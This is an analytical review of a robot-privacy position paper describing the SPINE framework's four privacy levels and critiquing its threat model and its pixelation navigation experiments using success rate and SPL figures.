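Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that designers must protect privacy across a robot's whole life cycle instead of fixing one part at a time. They divide the robot's work into understanding instructions, perceiving the surroundings, planning actions and interacting physically. Information that a robot removes at one stage can reappear at another. In their example, a robot hides people's faces, but its planning logs show that it often fetches medicine for tremors, so anyone who reads the logs could infer that a resident has Parkinson's disease.

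Their framework, SPINE, adjusts the whole system to one of four privacy levels:

| Level | Example | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Park | Few; the robot can use cloud services and keep its logs |
| 2, internal | Office corridor | Hide faces and other marks of identity |
| 3, confidential | Private office | Process data locally, mask the background, avoid private areas, encrypt session logs |
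| 4, restricted | Bathroom or bedroom | Use a TEE and volatile memory, limit or cut off the camera, wipe the memory after the task |

If any stage meets a condition for a higher level, the whole robot moves up to that level until the condition clears or someone audits it. This prevents a robot from hiding a face in its video while sending the same person's medical request to the cloud.

Level 4 includes nearly all of the privacy promise examined here, with its TEE, in-memory execution and wipe. But at that level the robot may also have to stop its task or switch off the camera and rely on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Lidar might be enough to detect a fall, but a robot would struggle to tell a sock from a cloth with it, so the bedroom robot's tidying fits poorly into the level meant for bedrooms. Lidar also poses a privacy risk. In 2020, Sami and colleagues used a robot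 vacuum's lidar to pick up vibrations from nearby objects and identified spoken digits with about 90% accuracy.

A TEE is also poorly suited to the adversaries in the paper. Fan and colleagues consider curious cloud providers, insiders with access to stored data, and observers who draw conclusions from the robot's behavior. Processing data locally and keeping less of it would stop much of what the first two could do. A TEE is most useful against malicious software on the robot, which is not among the three. The robot's detours around private areas can also show outside observers where those areas are.

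The researchers tested part of the framework by pixelating the images of a simulated robot that followed written directions through buildings. They measured its success rate, SR, and a score called SPL that also takes the length of its route into account:

SPL = average of S × l / max(p, l)

S is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, l is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the length of the route the robot took. Dividing SPL by SR gives the average route efficiency of the successful attempts. The table shows this calculation for their published results. K is the pixelation strength, and K = 1 means no pixelation.

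| K | Success, familiar buildings | Route efficiency | Success, new buildings | Route efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 91% | 51% | 84% |
| 4 | 63% | 86% | 59% | 84% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% | 36% | 75% |
| 16 | 40% | 65% | 38% | 68% |
| 32 | 39% | 66% | 34% | 70% |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that between K = 1 and K = 8 in familiar buildings, success fell by 30% but SPL fell by 43%. They conclude that pixelation breaks the link between perception and planning, and that the robot falls back on simple search patterns such as a random walk. But SPL falls automatically when the robot succeeds less often, and the efficiency of its successful routes fell by only 19% in familiar buildings and 11% in new ones. Even at K = 32, successful routes were about one and a half times as long as the shortest possible ones, which does not look like a random walk, although the robot may have wandered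 more when it failed.

The results support the claim that navigation worsens unevenly as privacy protection increases. Mild pixelation reduced performance only a little, stronger pixelation reduced it sharply, and the strongest settings reduced it only slightly further. In new buildings, mild pixelation coincided with a higher success rate, but this may be chance, since the results table gives no margins of error. The experiment measured only the effect on navigation, not whether someone could still recognise a face or read a document in the pixelated images, and the researchers acknowledge that K is not a full measure of privacy.

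A second experiment used a wheeled robot with a Jetson AGX Orin computer in a four-by-four-metre area divided into rooms. The robot drove normally from the living room to the kitchen, but had to pixelate its images or tilt its camera down before entering the study. The rules barred it from the bedroom, so it had no video from there to erase. This shows that a robot can follow different rules in different rooms, but neither experiment tested a TEE, in-memory execution or a wipe.
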